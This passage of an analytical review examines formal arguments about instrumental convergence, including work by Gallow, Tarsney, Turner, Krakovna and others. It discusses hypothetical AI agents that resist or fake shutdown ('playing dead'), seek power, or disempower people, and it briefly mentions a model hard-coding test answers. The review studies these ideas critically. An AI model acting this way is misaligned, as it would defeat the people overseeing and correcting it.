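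This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of convergent means. An agent that enhances its own intelligence may be less able to predict what it will do afterwards, and a disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by surviving. Gallow also points out that something can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

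Another bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and later choose between a and b, or change its desires so that it will later choose a. If it keeps them, it can pick whichever option it now prefers. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them gives it two possible worlds to choose from, rather than one. If the values of these three worlds are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, there is a 2/3 probability that keeping its desires is best.

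This calculation uses the agent's present desires to judge a future in which it has different ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, rationality alone wouldn't guarantee this bias. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he doesn't claim that the bias holds in every decision.

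The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes of independent, identically distributed value, the first is the best a tenth of the time, so the agent waits with probability 9/10. This holds both for an agent that predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and for one that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it.

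A probability of 9/10 is a substantial tendency. It resembles the results about terminal states and likewise grows as options accumulate. Gallow thinks the weak step is the inference from more choices to survival, resources or the destruction of humanity. His example is a game of Russian roulette. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With ten rounds there are eleven plans, and all but one begin by playing, because only playing can lead to further choices. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore probably play, even though the safe option guarantees its survival.

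Similarly, eliminating humanity might remove a threat to the agent's future choices, but it might also leave the agent with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. The biases can also conflict, since acts that lead to more choices often leave more to chance. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision a commenter described.

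In the same discussion, Gallow invited people who objected to his probability distribution to say which one he should use instead. The choice affects the result. Suppose each world independently has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 to the agent and is otherwise worth 0, as in the earlier example of goals that are hard to satisfy. This breaks the condition that values above and below the average are equally likely. If the agent chooses between an act that leads to one world for certain and a coin flip between two others, it prefers the certain outcome about 1 per cent of the time and the coin flip about 2 per cent of the time, because the coin flip has two chances of including a world the agent wants. Otherwise it is indifferent.

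*Instrumental Divergence* therefore leaves open how large the biases would be for real agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the idea of instrumental convergence, concedes that their size is an open question and that Gallow's analysis doesn't yield a bias towards self-preservation.

### Power as a range of lotteries

A general account of instrumental convergence also has to specify what counts as helping with a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nate Sharadin argues that neither probabilistic accounts of "promoting" a goal nor accounts based on fit support the dangerous versions of the thesis. Tarsney uses expected utility, counting one position as better for an agent than another if the best strategy available from it has a higher expected utility.

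Tarsney's model is a decision tree with a finite number of steps. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, until the agent reaches a final outcome. A complete strategy gives each final outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent's options at any point are the lotteries it can obtain from there. A goal assigns a utility to each final outcome, so the agent need not maximise a discounted sum of rewards.

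Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by a probability distribution over utility functions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, as the permutation theorems do, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely. It also gives some probability to every region of possible utilities, however small, and none to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes nothing else about the distribution, because a claim about convergence should hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

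He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions. Suppose an agent with random goals must choose between two positions, and picks at random if both are equally good for its goals. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

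Tarsney considers four ways in which position X might give an agent more power than position Y:

| Notion of power | What it requires | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery at Y is strictly inside the range at X | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | After some outcomes are swapped, X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | weak |
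| Permuted interiority | After some outcomes are swapped, every lottery at Y is strictly inside the range at X | strict |

Inclusion gives only strict convergence because the extra lotteries may be useless for a particular goal. Interiority is stronger because an agent at X can take any lottery available at Y and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it can therefore always do better at X than at Y, and it would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get from Y to X.

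Permuted inclusion resembles the copies in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but here an extra option may not change the odds of an agent's choice. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first lower lottery is the upper one with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery plus a second lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway, so the odds of going up or down remain even.

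Tarsney uses inclusion to derive some familiar instrumental goals. An agent that acquires free information can always ignore it, so learning removes none of its available lotteries. General-purpose resources such as money may add lotteries without removing any, though he admits this takes quite a bit of idealisation. Survival counts as a gain in power if a living agent could, by doing nothing, get the same lottery that its death would produce.

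The last assumption explains why Tarsney finds a tendency towards survival and Gallow doesn't. If living and doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as dying, then an agent that survives keeps the one option it would have had by dying and gains others. In Gallow's grand worlds, living and doing nothing is a different outcome from dying, and the agent may prefer to die. Turner and colleagues use a third description, in which being shut down is one state with its own reward. All three conclusions can follow correctly from their descriptions, but an observer can't choose between the descriptions using mathematics alone.

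### Options that power can't rank

In real choices, each option usually rules out something the other allows, so neither option's range of lotteries includes the other's. Swapping outcomes makes more positions comparable, but Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can be a convergent goal. To be one, a ranking would have to be at least weakly convergent, and strictly convergent wherever it puts one position above another.

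His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. With the power to exclude, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the power to promote, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/12. Two agents face this choice. One is easy to please, with nine good outcomes worth 1 and one bad outcome worth 0. The other is hard to please, with one good outcome and nine bad ones.

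| Agent | Expected utility with the power to exclude | Expected utility with the power to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers to exclude the one outcome it dislikes. The hard-to-please agent cares more about raising the probability of the one outcome it wants. These preferences stay the same however we rearrange each agent's utilities among the outcomes, so every member of an orbit has the same preference.

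To complete the proof, Tarsney considers two distributions, each giving nearly all its probability to goals close to one of these types. Both meet his conditions, but nearly all agents prefer to exclude under one and to promote under the other. Any ranking of the two powers, including a tie, therefore fails for at least one distribution. An average of the agent's ability to bring about each possible event would also fail, even though it might match the ordinary idea of power quite well.

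Even an observer who accepts that goals are random draws from orbits has this problem, because they still have to know which orbits are likely. They may need to know whether the agent likes many outcomes or few, though not which ones it likes. POWER can rank these two positions, but the order depends on the distribution of goals.

### Absolute power

Tarsney thinks predictions improve when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can have a higher expected utility for any agent, because an agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome. Whether an agent is easy or hard to please no longer affects which position is best for it, though it does affect how much the agent would give up to reach that position.

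Suppose an agent has the power to exclude one of the ten outcomes and can gamble that power for a chance at absolute power. If the gamble fails, the agent gets an outcome worth 0. The hard-to-please agent has an expected value of only 1/9 without gambling, so it should gamble if its chance of success is above 1/9. The easy-to-please agent is already certain of a good outcome, so it has nothing to gain. If the easy-to-please agent had only the power to promote, it would need a chance of success above 11/12. Tarsney therefore expects absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless their other prospects are already very good or the downsides are very large.

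Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. If an agent can bring about any outcome it chooses with probability 0.99, its expected utility is at least 99 per cent of what absolute power would give it, on a scale where its worst outcome is worth 0. An observer needs to know very little about the agent's goals to see why it would want that much power.

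The prediction is much less informative if future AI agents live in a world like ours. Tarsney notes that even the most powerful people today can't realistically hope for anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power typically carries great risks and rules out other good things, such as a quiet and carefree private life. In such a world, agents may have to choose between positions that we can't rank by any notion of power without information about the agents' goals.

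An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself. Tarsney thinks this would rule out absolute convergence, since a strong enough aversion could outweigh any advantage of power. The weaker forms might survive, because someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think an aversion to power more likely than an attraction to it. He thinks a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But he offers no argument that real AI agents will have random or nearly random goals, and he allows that their values may predictably make them uninterested in power.

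## From optimal policies to trained agents

Nobody computes an optimal policy for a large real-world task. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result depends on which actions the network tried. In the branching world with a reward of 1 per step in shutdown and 1.1 in R-up, going right is optimal at γ = 0.95. But a network that shuts down in most of its early attempts, and never tries staying in R-up, will learn to shut down. The theorems about optimal policies still hold in this environment, but they don't apply to this network because its policy isn't optimal.

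A network may also behave perfectly throughout training and then do something unwanted in a new situation, because many different goals would have produced the same behaviour in training. So a result about trained agents has to allow for agents that choose badly, and it has to include some account of what the network learns from training.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing a parameter easily redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameter can be a utility function, the reward used in training or any other setting.

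In the simplest example, a number from 1 to 6 controls Pac-Man. He dies immediately at setting 1 and survives at the other five. The number isn't a goal, but Pac-Man is still retargetable because changing it from 1 to any other number saves him. If he walked into the ghost at every setting, he wouldn't be retargetable.

For the general definition, let A and B be two sets of outcomes and θ a parameter. The decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit of parameters, there are n permutations that meet three conditions whenever θ makes A more likely than B:

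- Each permutation turns θ into a parameter that makes B more likely than A.
- The new parameter is one that the decision-maker could actually have.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even if they start from different values of θ.

The main theorem is that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B. The proof matches parameters the way the earlier proofs match goals, and it does not require the decision-maker to be any good at achieving its goals.

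### Decision-makers that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli prove that several imperfect ways of choosing are retargetable, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged. A satisficer picks at random from the options above some threshold. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's utility and a higher "temperature" T makes the choice more random. The proof also covers agents that look at a few random options and take the best, and agents that always pick the worst option. More generally, it covers any procedure that depends only on the options' expected utilities.

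The table shows the probability of death in the three-outcome Pac-Man game, which Turner and Tadepalli use again here. Each row covers two of the six ways to assign the utilities.

| Utility of death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 | 0.333 |

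Every column averages exactly 1/3. Any procedure that treats the three outcomes alike apart from their utilities must give this average, because death is one of the three. The tendency to survive therefore comes entirely from the list of outcomes. An agent that chooses at random is as likely to survive, on average, as a perfect maximiser, so it is a stretch to say that all these decision-makers "seek" power. Better optimisation makes the agent more decisive about each goal but does not change the average.

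The satisficer also shows how little the theorem can guarantee. It favours survival for two of the six assignments and is indifferent for the other four. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that the assignments favouring survival be at least twice as many as those against it, and here there are none against it.

A trained network's choices may not depend only on expected utility. For example, training might give a robot a habit of stopping whenever somebody shouts "stop", whatever its other goals are. Changing the utilities may not redirect this robot, so Turner and Tadepalli need a separate argument for learned policies.

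### Learned policies in Montezuma's Revenge

They make this argument with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts on a platform in the first room and can jump or move up, down, left or right.

Whether a retargetable decision-maker tends to keep the player alive depends on whether its parameter redirects the player's immediate action or its final outcome. Suppose the player will die unless it starts by climbing down. A simple learner might try each of the five opening actions, estimate its reward and choose the best. If rewards attach directly to actions, then for most rewards this learner will choose one of the other four actions and die. A planner that chooses based on the final outcome will usually climb down, because most outcomes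 require the player to be alive.

Turner and Tadepalli next consider a planner that aims for the highest-reward game screen it can be on after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, since the room, score and inventory can all vary there. So under most assignments of rewards to screens, the planner leaves the room.

The example for a learned policy uses a reward function that adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet the player holds at the end. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. Changing the items' values therefore can't redirect it to another room, so the theorem doesn't apply.

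Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The player can finish with nothing or with a key if it stays in the first room. It can also finish with a sword, or with both items, if it leaves. Turner and Tadepalli assume that each item gives a different positive reward. They reason that if the trained player stays for the key, the key's reward must be larger than the sword's, so swapping the two rewards would make the player leave to get the sword.

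This result depends mainly on their assumption that all payments are positive. Holding both items then always pays more than holding the key alone, so a player that knows how to get both should leave the first room under every allowed setting, even without swapping any payments. If payments could be negative, a player might do best by staying in the first room with nothing, and swapping two negative payments wouldn't change that.

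Go-Explore, an algorithm that can solve the game, can probably find far more of the possible inventories. Turner and Tadepalli speculate more generally that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can direct them towards many outcomes. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and sufficiently advanced ones to produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward. In 2022, they thought this wasn't yet a danger because agents couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions.

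This part of the paper extrapolates plausibly from one game rather than proving a theorem. Retargetability also makes a training method useful to its designers, who don't choose rewards at random. Even if a method can produce power-seeking agents under most settings, its designers may still be able to find a setting that doesn't.

### Goals compatible with training

Designers can rule out many goals by choosing the reward and checking the agent's behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether most of the remaining goals still favour avoiding shutdown. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training. They assume the agent learns one of these, which may differ from the reward its designers used.

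In the game CoinRun, an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour is consistent with either a goal of reaching the coin or a goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation despite correct feedback in training.

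Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a state it has never visited. One action leads to shutdown, and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. Under the new goal, shutting down is no longer optimal. They argue that the new goal is just as compatible with training as the old one, because the agent visited neither state during training. If n states are suitable for the swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

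A state is suitable if the agent can collect its reward often enough to outweigh a single visit. In this model the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the power paper a shut-down agent receives it forever. The agent therefore needs a much larger reward to prefer shutdown. At γ = 0.9, an agent that can stay forever in a neighbouring room with a reward of 1 will shut down only if shutdown has a reward of at least 10.

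In a corridor of rooms one step apart, where the agent can stay in any room, going to room k and staying there is worth γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ) discounted visits, counted from the agent's next step. A room is worth swapping if this value is more than 1. At γ = 0.9 the first 22 rooms qualify, so at least 22/23 of compatible goals, or about 96 per cent, favour avoiding shutdown. More rooms qualify when the agent is more farsighted. At γ = 0.99 the first 459 do, and the share is at least 459/460, or about 99.8 per cent.

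"Probable" and "predictive" in the paper's title are terms from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who thinks definitions of an AI's "objective" should have both properties. For Krakovna and Kramar, an incentive to seek power is probable if it is likely to arise in trained agents, and predictive if it lets people foresee undesirable behaviour in new situations. They haven't measured how often trained agents have the incentive. It is probable given their assumptions:

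- The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and the agent is farsighted enough.
- The agent can't get back from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent might shut down to escape future punishments. But the random choice of goal is much harder to accept, as CoinRun illustrates. In unfamiliar levels, the agent there applied a feature it had learned, the end of the level, rather than assigning rewards at random. If a network also learns "being switched off" as a feature, the value it puts on shutdown in a new building will probably resemble the value it put on shutdown during training. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that the shutdown state is new. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover an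 agent that practised shutting down in training, unless one treats each new place to shut down as a state whose reward is unrelated to the others. Thorstad's doubts about random goals also apply to this smaller set of goals.

The proof also seems to need a condition that the paper doesn't list. Suppose a robot stays in its depot throughout training, earning 1 per step, but could have left through a one-way door to a new site. One goal compatible with this behavior gives a single reward of 5 for shutting down at the new site and nothing for anything else there. At γ = 0.9, staying in the depot is worth 10 and leaving to shut down is worth about 5, so the robot stays. If we swap the reward for shutdown with that of a room next to the entrance, the robot can collect 5 per step by leaving, which is worth about 41.5. The new goal isn't compatible with the robot's behavior, because it would have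 made the robot leave during training. This problem doesn't arise if the robot couldn't have reached the new site by itself, for instance because people carry it there later.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more generally that both informal and formal accounts of why agents would resist shutdown need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. How likely agents are to resist also affects how much designers should give up to make them easy to shut down. If resistance is likely by default, a less capable agent that reliably stops may be the better choice.

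### Small changes to an agent that accepts shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar assume a complete break between training and the new situation. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) instead start with an environment in which agents shut down and ask whether they would still do so after a small change to that environment.

They first consider policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within some margin of optimal reaches shutdown in at most 20 steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin reaches shutdown in at most 21 steps on average, provided that no other state there closely resembles shutdown. Two states count as similar if they offer similar rewards and each action leads to similar states with similar probabilities.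 This comparison allows small differences, whereas the theorems about copies of options need exact symmetry.

The resemblance condition rules out "playing dead". Gunter and colleagues construct an environment with a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that one action gives the agent a tiny chance of waking up at each step. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the agent will stay in that state for about 1,000 steps on average and then resume what it was doing. Digital organisms in evolution experiments have behaved similarly.

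In the formal version, every route that used to lead to shutdown now leads to the imitation, so no policy can reach real shutdown. The agent could stay in the imitation forever, but nearly optimal policies take the action that lets it wake. The example therefore shows an agent using an escape route that the change created, not an agent choosing a fake shutdown over a real one.

Their notion of safety is also weak in some respects. Any environment counts as safe if every step has an added one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, because the agent will then shut down within a million steps on average. An agent may also resist shutdown for a while before accepting it. The change the theorem permits may be too small to cover the differences between a laboratory test and ordinary use.

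The other result in Gunter and colleagues' paper concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model that has finished training. Here a state includes the model's internal numerical representation of the text it has received and facts about the world that it can't observe. An action is the next piece of text it produces. If the model shuts down with high probability on one set of inputs, the theorem limits how quickly that probability can fall as the inputs change. Testers could estimate the starting probability by running the model many times and counting how often it shuts down. The theorem assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its input, and the permitted changes may again be impractically small. But the result doesn't depend on the model having a goal, or on anyone knowing what reward it received.

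### Turner's reservation about reward

In 2022, Turner came to think that much writing about reinforcement learning, including his own, had misunderstood reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. Turner argues that training with rewards needn't produce such an agent.

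On his account, reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. A robot that receives reward for delivering boxes might come to value deliveries, tidy shelves, or people's approval, or it might acquire habits that don't amount to a goal. The reward function would help cause any of these results, but it needn't describe the one that occurs.

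In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards that follow its actions, without first learning a model of the environment. Others dispute the essay's general claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The questioner asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms this is true of.

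Turner has since said that the power paper very strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and he has added disclaimers to it. He thinks the retargetability paper makes the mistake to a lesser degree and has some chance of applying to realistic agents. In an earlier online exchange, a critic told him that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would require infinite computation, so it tells us little about real agents. Turner replied that researchers should understand the ideal case before studying departures from it. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that his work was much less useful because he hadn't listened.

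He still finds the theorems informative about agents that plan by comparing outcomes, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce. For such an agent, the relevant utility function is the one it uses internally to compare the outcomes it can represent.

He now thinks reward optimizers are somewhat more likely than he believed in 2022. One of his original arguments was that a network couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He also doesn't count it as evidence against his view when a model passes a coding test by hard-coding the expected answers, because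 the model could have many motives for satisfying the test in an unintended way.

If Turner is right, the theorems about MDPs still hold, but R has to stand for a goal that the agent has. A result about most reward functions is then no longer a result about most of the rewards that designers might use in training. Krakovna and Kramar's argument already allows the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it optimally. The retargetability theorem can use the training reward as its parameter without assuming that the network values reward. Applying it this way requires showing that changing the training reward redirects the trained agent, and Turner and Tadepalli argue this in detail only for simple learners and one video game.

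Gunter and colleagues' result about nearly optimal policies applies only if the agent stays close to optimal for a known reward after the environment changes. An agent that has learned a different goal may not, as happened in CoinRun. Their result about fixed policies does not have this limitation, because it depends only on what the model does.

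## Predicting side effects on other agents

An MDP has only one agent, so the theorems compare what that agent can do after each of its actions. But people worry about side effects mostly because they affect others. An agent may destroy options it could have used itself, take options from others because it wants them, or ruin options that matter only to others. The theorems give some reason to expect agents to preserve their own options, and perhaps to take useful ones from others. They imply almost nothing about damage that doesn't affect the agent's own prospects.

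### The vase

Turner and colleagues consider a robot moving through a room that contains a vase. The robot can leave the vase whole and still break it later, but it can't undo the damage. They suggest that optimal policies therefore tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately.

The strength of this tendency depends on what the robot could do with a whole vase. In a made-up world with three states, the robot starts by entering the room either carefully, which leaves the vase whole, or carelessly, which breaks it. It can then stay in that state forever or, if the vase is whole, break it. With independent, uniformly random rewards, the robot's POWER is 2/3 when the vase is whole and 1/2 when it is broken. Yet careful entry is optimal for only half of goals, because a robot that gets more reward from a broken vase does best to break it immediately. The option to break the vase later increases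 POWER without giving the robot a reason to enter carefully.

Careful entry is optimal for more goals if a whole vase leads to several outcomes that a broken one doesn't. Suppose the robot could leave a whole vase on the table, move it to a shelf or fill it with flowers, while a broken vase could only be a heap of shards. Entering carefully is then best for about three-quarters of a farsighted robot's goals. If the modeller instead lists nine patterns of shards and only one position for the whole vase, breaking it at once is best for about nine-tenths of goals. The prediction therefore holds only if whole objects lead to more outcomes that count as different under the robot's goals than broken ones do. That is plausible for vases and most tools, but it doesn't follow from physics, since shards can lie on a floor in far more ways than a vase can stand on a table.

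The prediction also fails for the box-moving robot described earlier. Many rearrangements of its goal would give the robot a reason to be careful, but its designers chose a goal under which a broken vase is as good as a whole one.

### Two plots each

The next example is also made up. Agents A and B own two plots of land each. Each agent settles permanently on one of its own plots, and every plot has an independent, uniformly random reward for each agent. By the n/(n + 1) rule, both have a POWER of 2/3. If A takes one of B's plots, the result is:

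| | A's POWER | B's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| After | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/4 |

A gains 1/12 and B loses 1/6. B loses more because a second plot adds more POWER than a third.

Taking the plot always increases A's POWER, but the new plot is the best of A's three for only a third of goals, and A would never use it for the rest. If taking it reduces A's reward at all, it is therefore optimal for at most a third of goals. If the reduction is c, the new plot must beat both of A's own by more than c, which happens with probability (1 − c)³/3. That is about 24 per cent for c = 0.1 and 4 per cent for c = 0.5. An action can thus increase POWER without being optimal for most goals, as with the inn that offers more POWER but is usually a detour.

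The prediction changes when other agents own nearly everything. Suppose A has 99 neighbours with two plots each and can take any single plot for free. A's favourite of the 200 plots belongs to a neighbour for 99 per cent of goals, so A will almost certainly take a neighbour's plot. But any particular neighbour loses a plot for only 1 per cent of goals, because A needs just one.

The last result depends on A being satisfied with one plot. If A wants to grow as much wheat as possible, every plot helps, and A will take all 198 unless taking a plot loses A more value than its wheat adds. To predict how much an agent will take, an observer therefore has to know both the number of options and whether more resources eventually stop helping the agent achieve its goal.

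### Harm that makes no difference to the agent

Now suppose A burns its rubbish and the smoke ruins one of B's plots. B's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, just as it did when A took a plot, but A's stays at 2/3.

If A could haul the rubbish away instead, the theorems would give no reason to expect it to, because neither choice leaves A with more options. If a modeller gives A independent rewards for "B's plot is clean" and "B's plot is ruined", each outcome is better for half of A's possible goals. If A's goal doesn't depend on the state of B's plot, A will do whatever is cheaper, and burning rubbish is usually cheaper than hauling it.

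An agent gains no power from causing a lot of ordinary damage, including pollution, noise and the box robot's broken vase. A designer therefore can't expect to prevent this damage just by making the agent less inclined to seek power. The objective has to include some reason to avoid the harm, such as a penalty for side effects.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power.

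Turner defines a catastrophe for an agent as an event that destroys its ability to get what it wants. Almost any event is a catastrophe for some possible agent. For example, one tied shoelace is a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied one. An *objective* catastrophe destroys the ability of many agents, with many different goals, to get what they want. Turner's example is an asteroid strike, after which people, AI systems and trout would all find it hard to survive or to do much else. The affected agents don't have to be present. Smashing a fish tank makes it impossible for a fish to live there, even if the tank held no fish.

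An AI takeover differs from an asteroid strike because one agent ends up better off. Turner illustrates this with a settler who loses a settlement to an invader. The invader can do many things with the land, including leaving so that the settler can have it back. The settler's goals can still be achieved, but only by someone who has no reason to pursue them. A commenter pointed out that an AI that avoided only objective catastrophes would still have an incentive to take power from humanity. Turner replied that he wasn't thinking of having an AI optimise directly for avoiding them, and that "objective catastrophe" was just a useful concept.

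The conjecture relies on two claims:

- As long as people keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high, so no catastrophe has happened.
- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

Turner supports the claim about control by arguing that human goals aren't as delicate as the shoelace goal. Much of what people value adds up over different times and places, so after a loss in one place they can still improve things elsewhere if they have energy, time and competence. He considers a trauma that leaves only humans unable to get what they want, and replies that its victims would also be worse at surviving or at building red cubes. The trauma would therefore reduce their power in general, and wouldn't show that human values are fragile.

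The claim is close to true by definition if "control" means the ability to bring about a good future. It is less certain if "control" means only that people still make the important decisions, because people can make terrible decisions and lose things that no later decision will restore. Turner also limits the conjecture to a single smart AI acting on the world and leaves out the wider consequences of many people deploying such systems.

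### Exceptions and two readings

Turner counts a goal as aligned only if all its optimal policies for a sufficiently farsighted agent do what people want. This makes the class of unaligned goals very broad, and he gives exceptions to the conjecture. If doing nothing is the only optimal policy for a goal, the goal is unaligned but harmless. If a goal rewards harming people for its own sake, its optimal policy may be catastrophic, but not because of an incentive to gain power. A badly managed power grid could also set off a nuclear war without any AI trying to gain control. An optimal policy for tic-tac-toe won't take over the world, but the conjecture covers only agents acting in the real world or in another sufficiently complex environment with several agents.

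The conjecture can be read as a weak or a strong claim. The weak claim is that if a goal that isn't malicious has a catastrophic optimal policy, the cause is an incentive to seek power. The strong claim is that most unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies. Someone could accept the weak claim while thinking that goals with such policies are rare.

A commenter on Turner's post argued that he intended the weak reading but that his wording suggested something else. The commenter's analogy was that people teleported to the Moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but they wouldn't survive even with oxygen, since other things there would kill them. Similarly, "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of power" doesn't strictly imply that removing the incentive to seek power would prevent the catastrophes. The weak reading does support this inference, which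 makes it more useful to designers, but it gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is if they fail to remove the incentive.

The theorems about most goals are closer to the strong reading because they count goals. But they count the goals for which an agent keeps *its own* options open, while the conjecture is about what happens to other agents.

### Agents that both want power

Turner argues for a connection by pointing out that not everyone can be king. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, whose identical reward functions reward each agent for its own power. They can still compete, just as two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible compete for the coffee. Each wants the coffee for itself, so they want different futures.

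Suppose Ogre and Giant have each gained as much power as they can while the other is around. Most of the things Ogre might want to do require resources, and Giant will stop Ogre from using some of them to protect its own power. Ogre could therefore gain more power by removing Giant. Turner thinks that most agents will face similar competition even if power isn't their final goal, because they need the same resources, though it may take a while for them to come into conflict.

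He later described a world where this argument fails. The universe has two halves that can't affect each other. People live in one, and an AI acts in the other after they have given it a utility function. The people and the AI value the whole universe by adding up the value of its halves. Whatever the AI does, the people's half contributes the same amount to the AI's total, so an AI that considers only the causal effects of its actions gains nothing by seeking power over the people.

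Aligning the AI would still be hard in this world. Its designers could give it an incomplete goal, or training could produce a different goal from the one they intended. Its half of the universe might then be worth very little, but the people would be safe. Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking depends on the environment as well as the goal, and that "smart AI plus instrumental convergence" doesn't always lead to harm. However, he notes that an AI using another decision theory might commit itself to some form of blackmail.

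The real world is not divided like this, but the example is still useful because it separates two things an observer has to establish: that the agent wants more options and that it can get them at people's expense.

### From keeping options to disempowering people

In the discussion at the end of the power paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. They cite earlier work on games between a person and an artificial agent, in which an agent that minimises the person's empowerment behaves as an adversary and one that maximises it is helpful. This is evidence that disempowering people would be bad for them, but not that agents with other goals would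 disempower them.

The argument that AI threatens humanity needs a premise Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered. He argues that the theorems are more naturally read as support for a different premise, "Shutdown Avoidance", the claim that an agent already pursuing such goals would probably resist being switched off. Shutdown Avoidance would answer people who say we could just unplug a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that the system would become dangerous.

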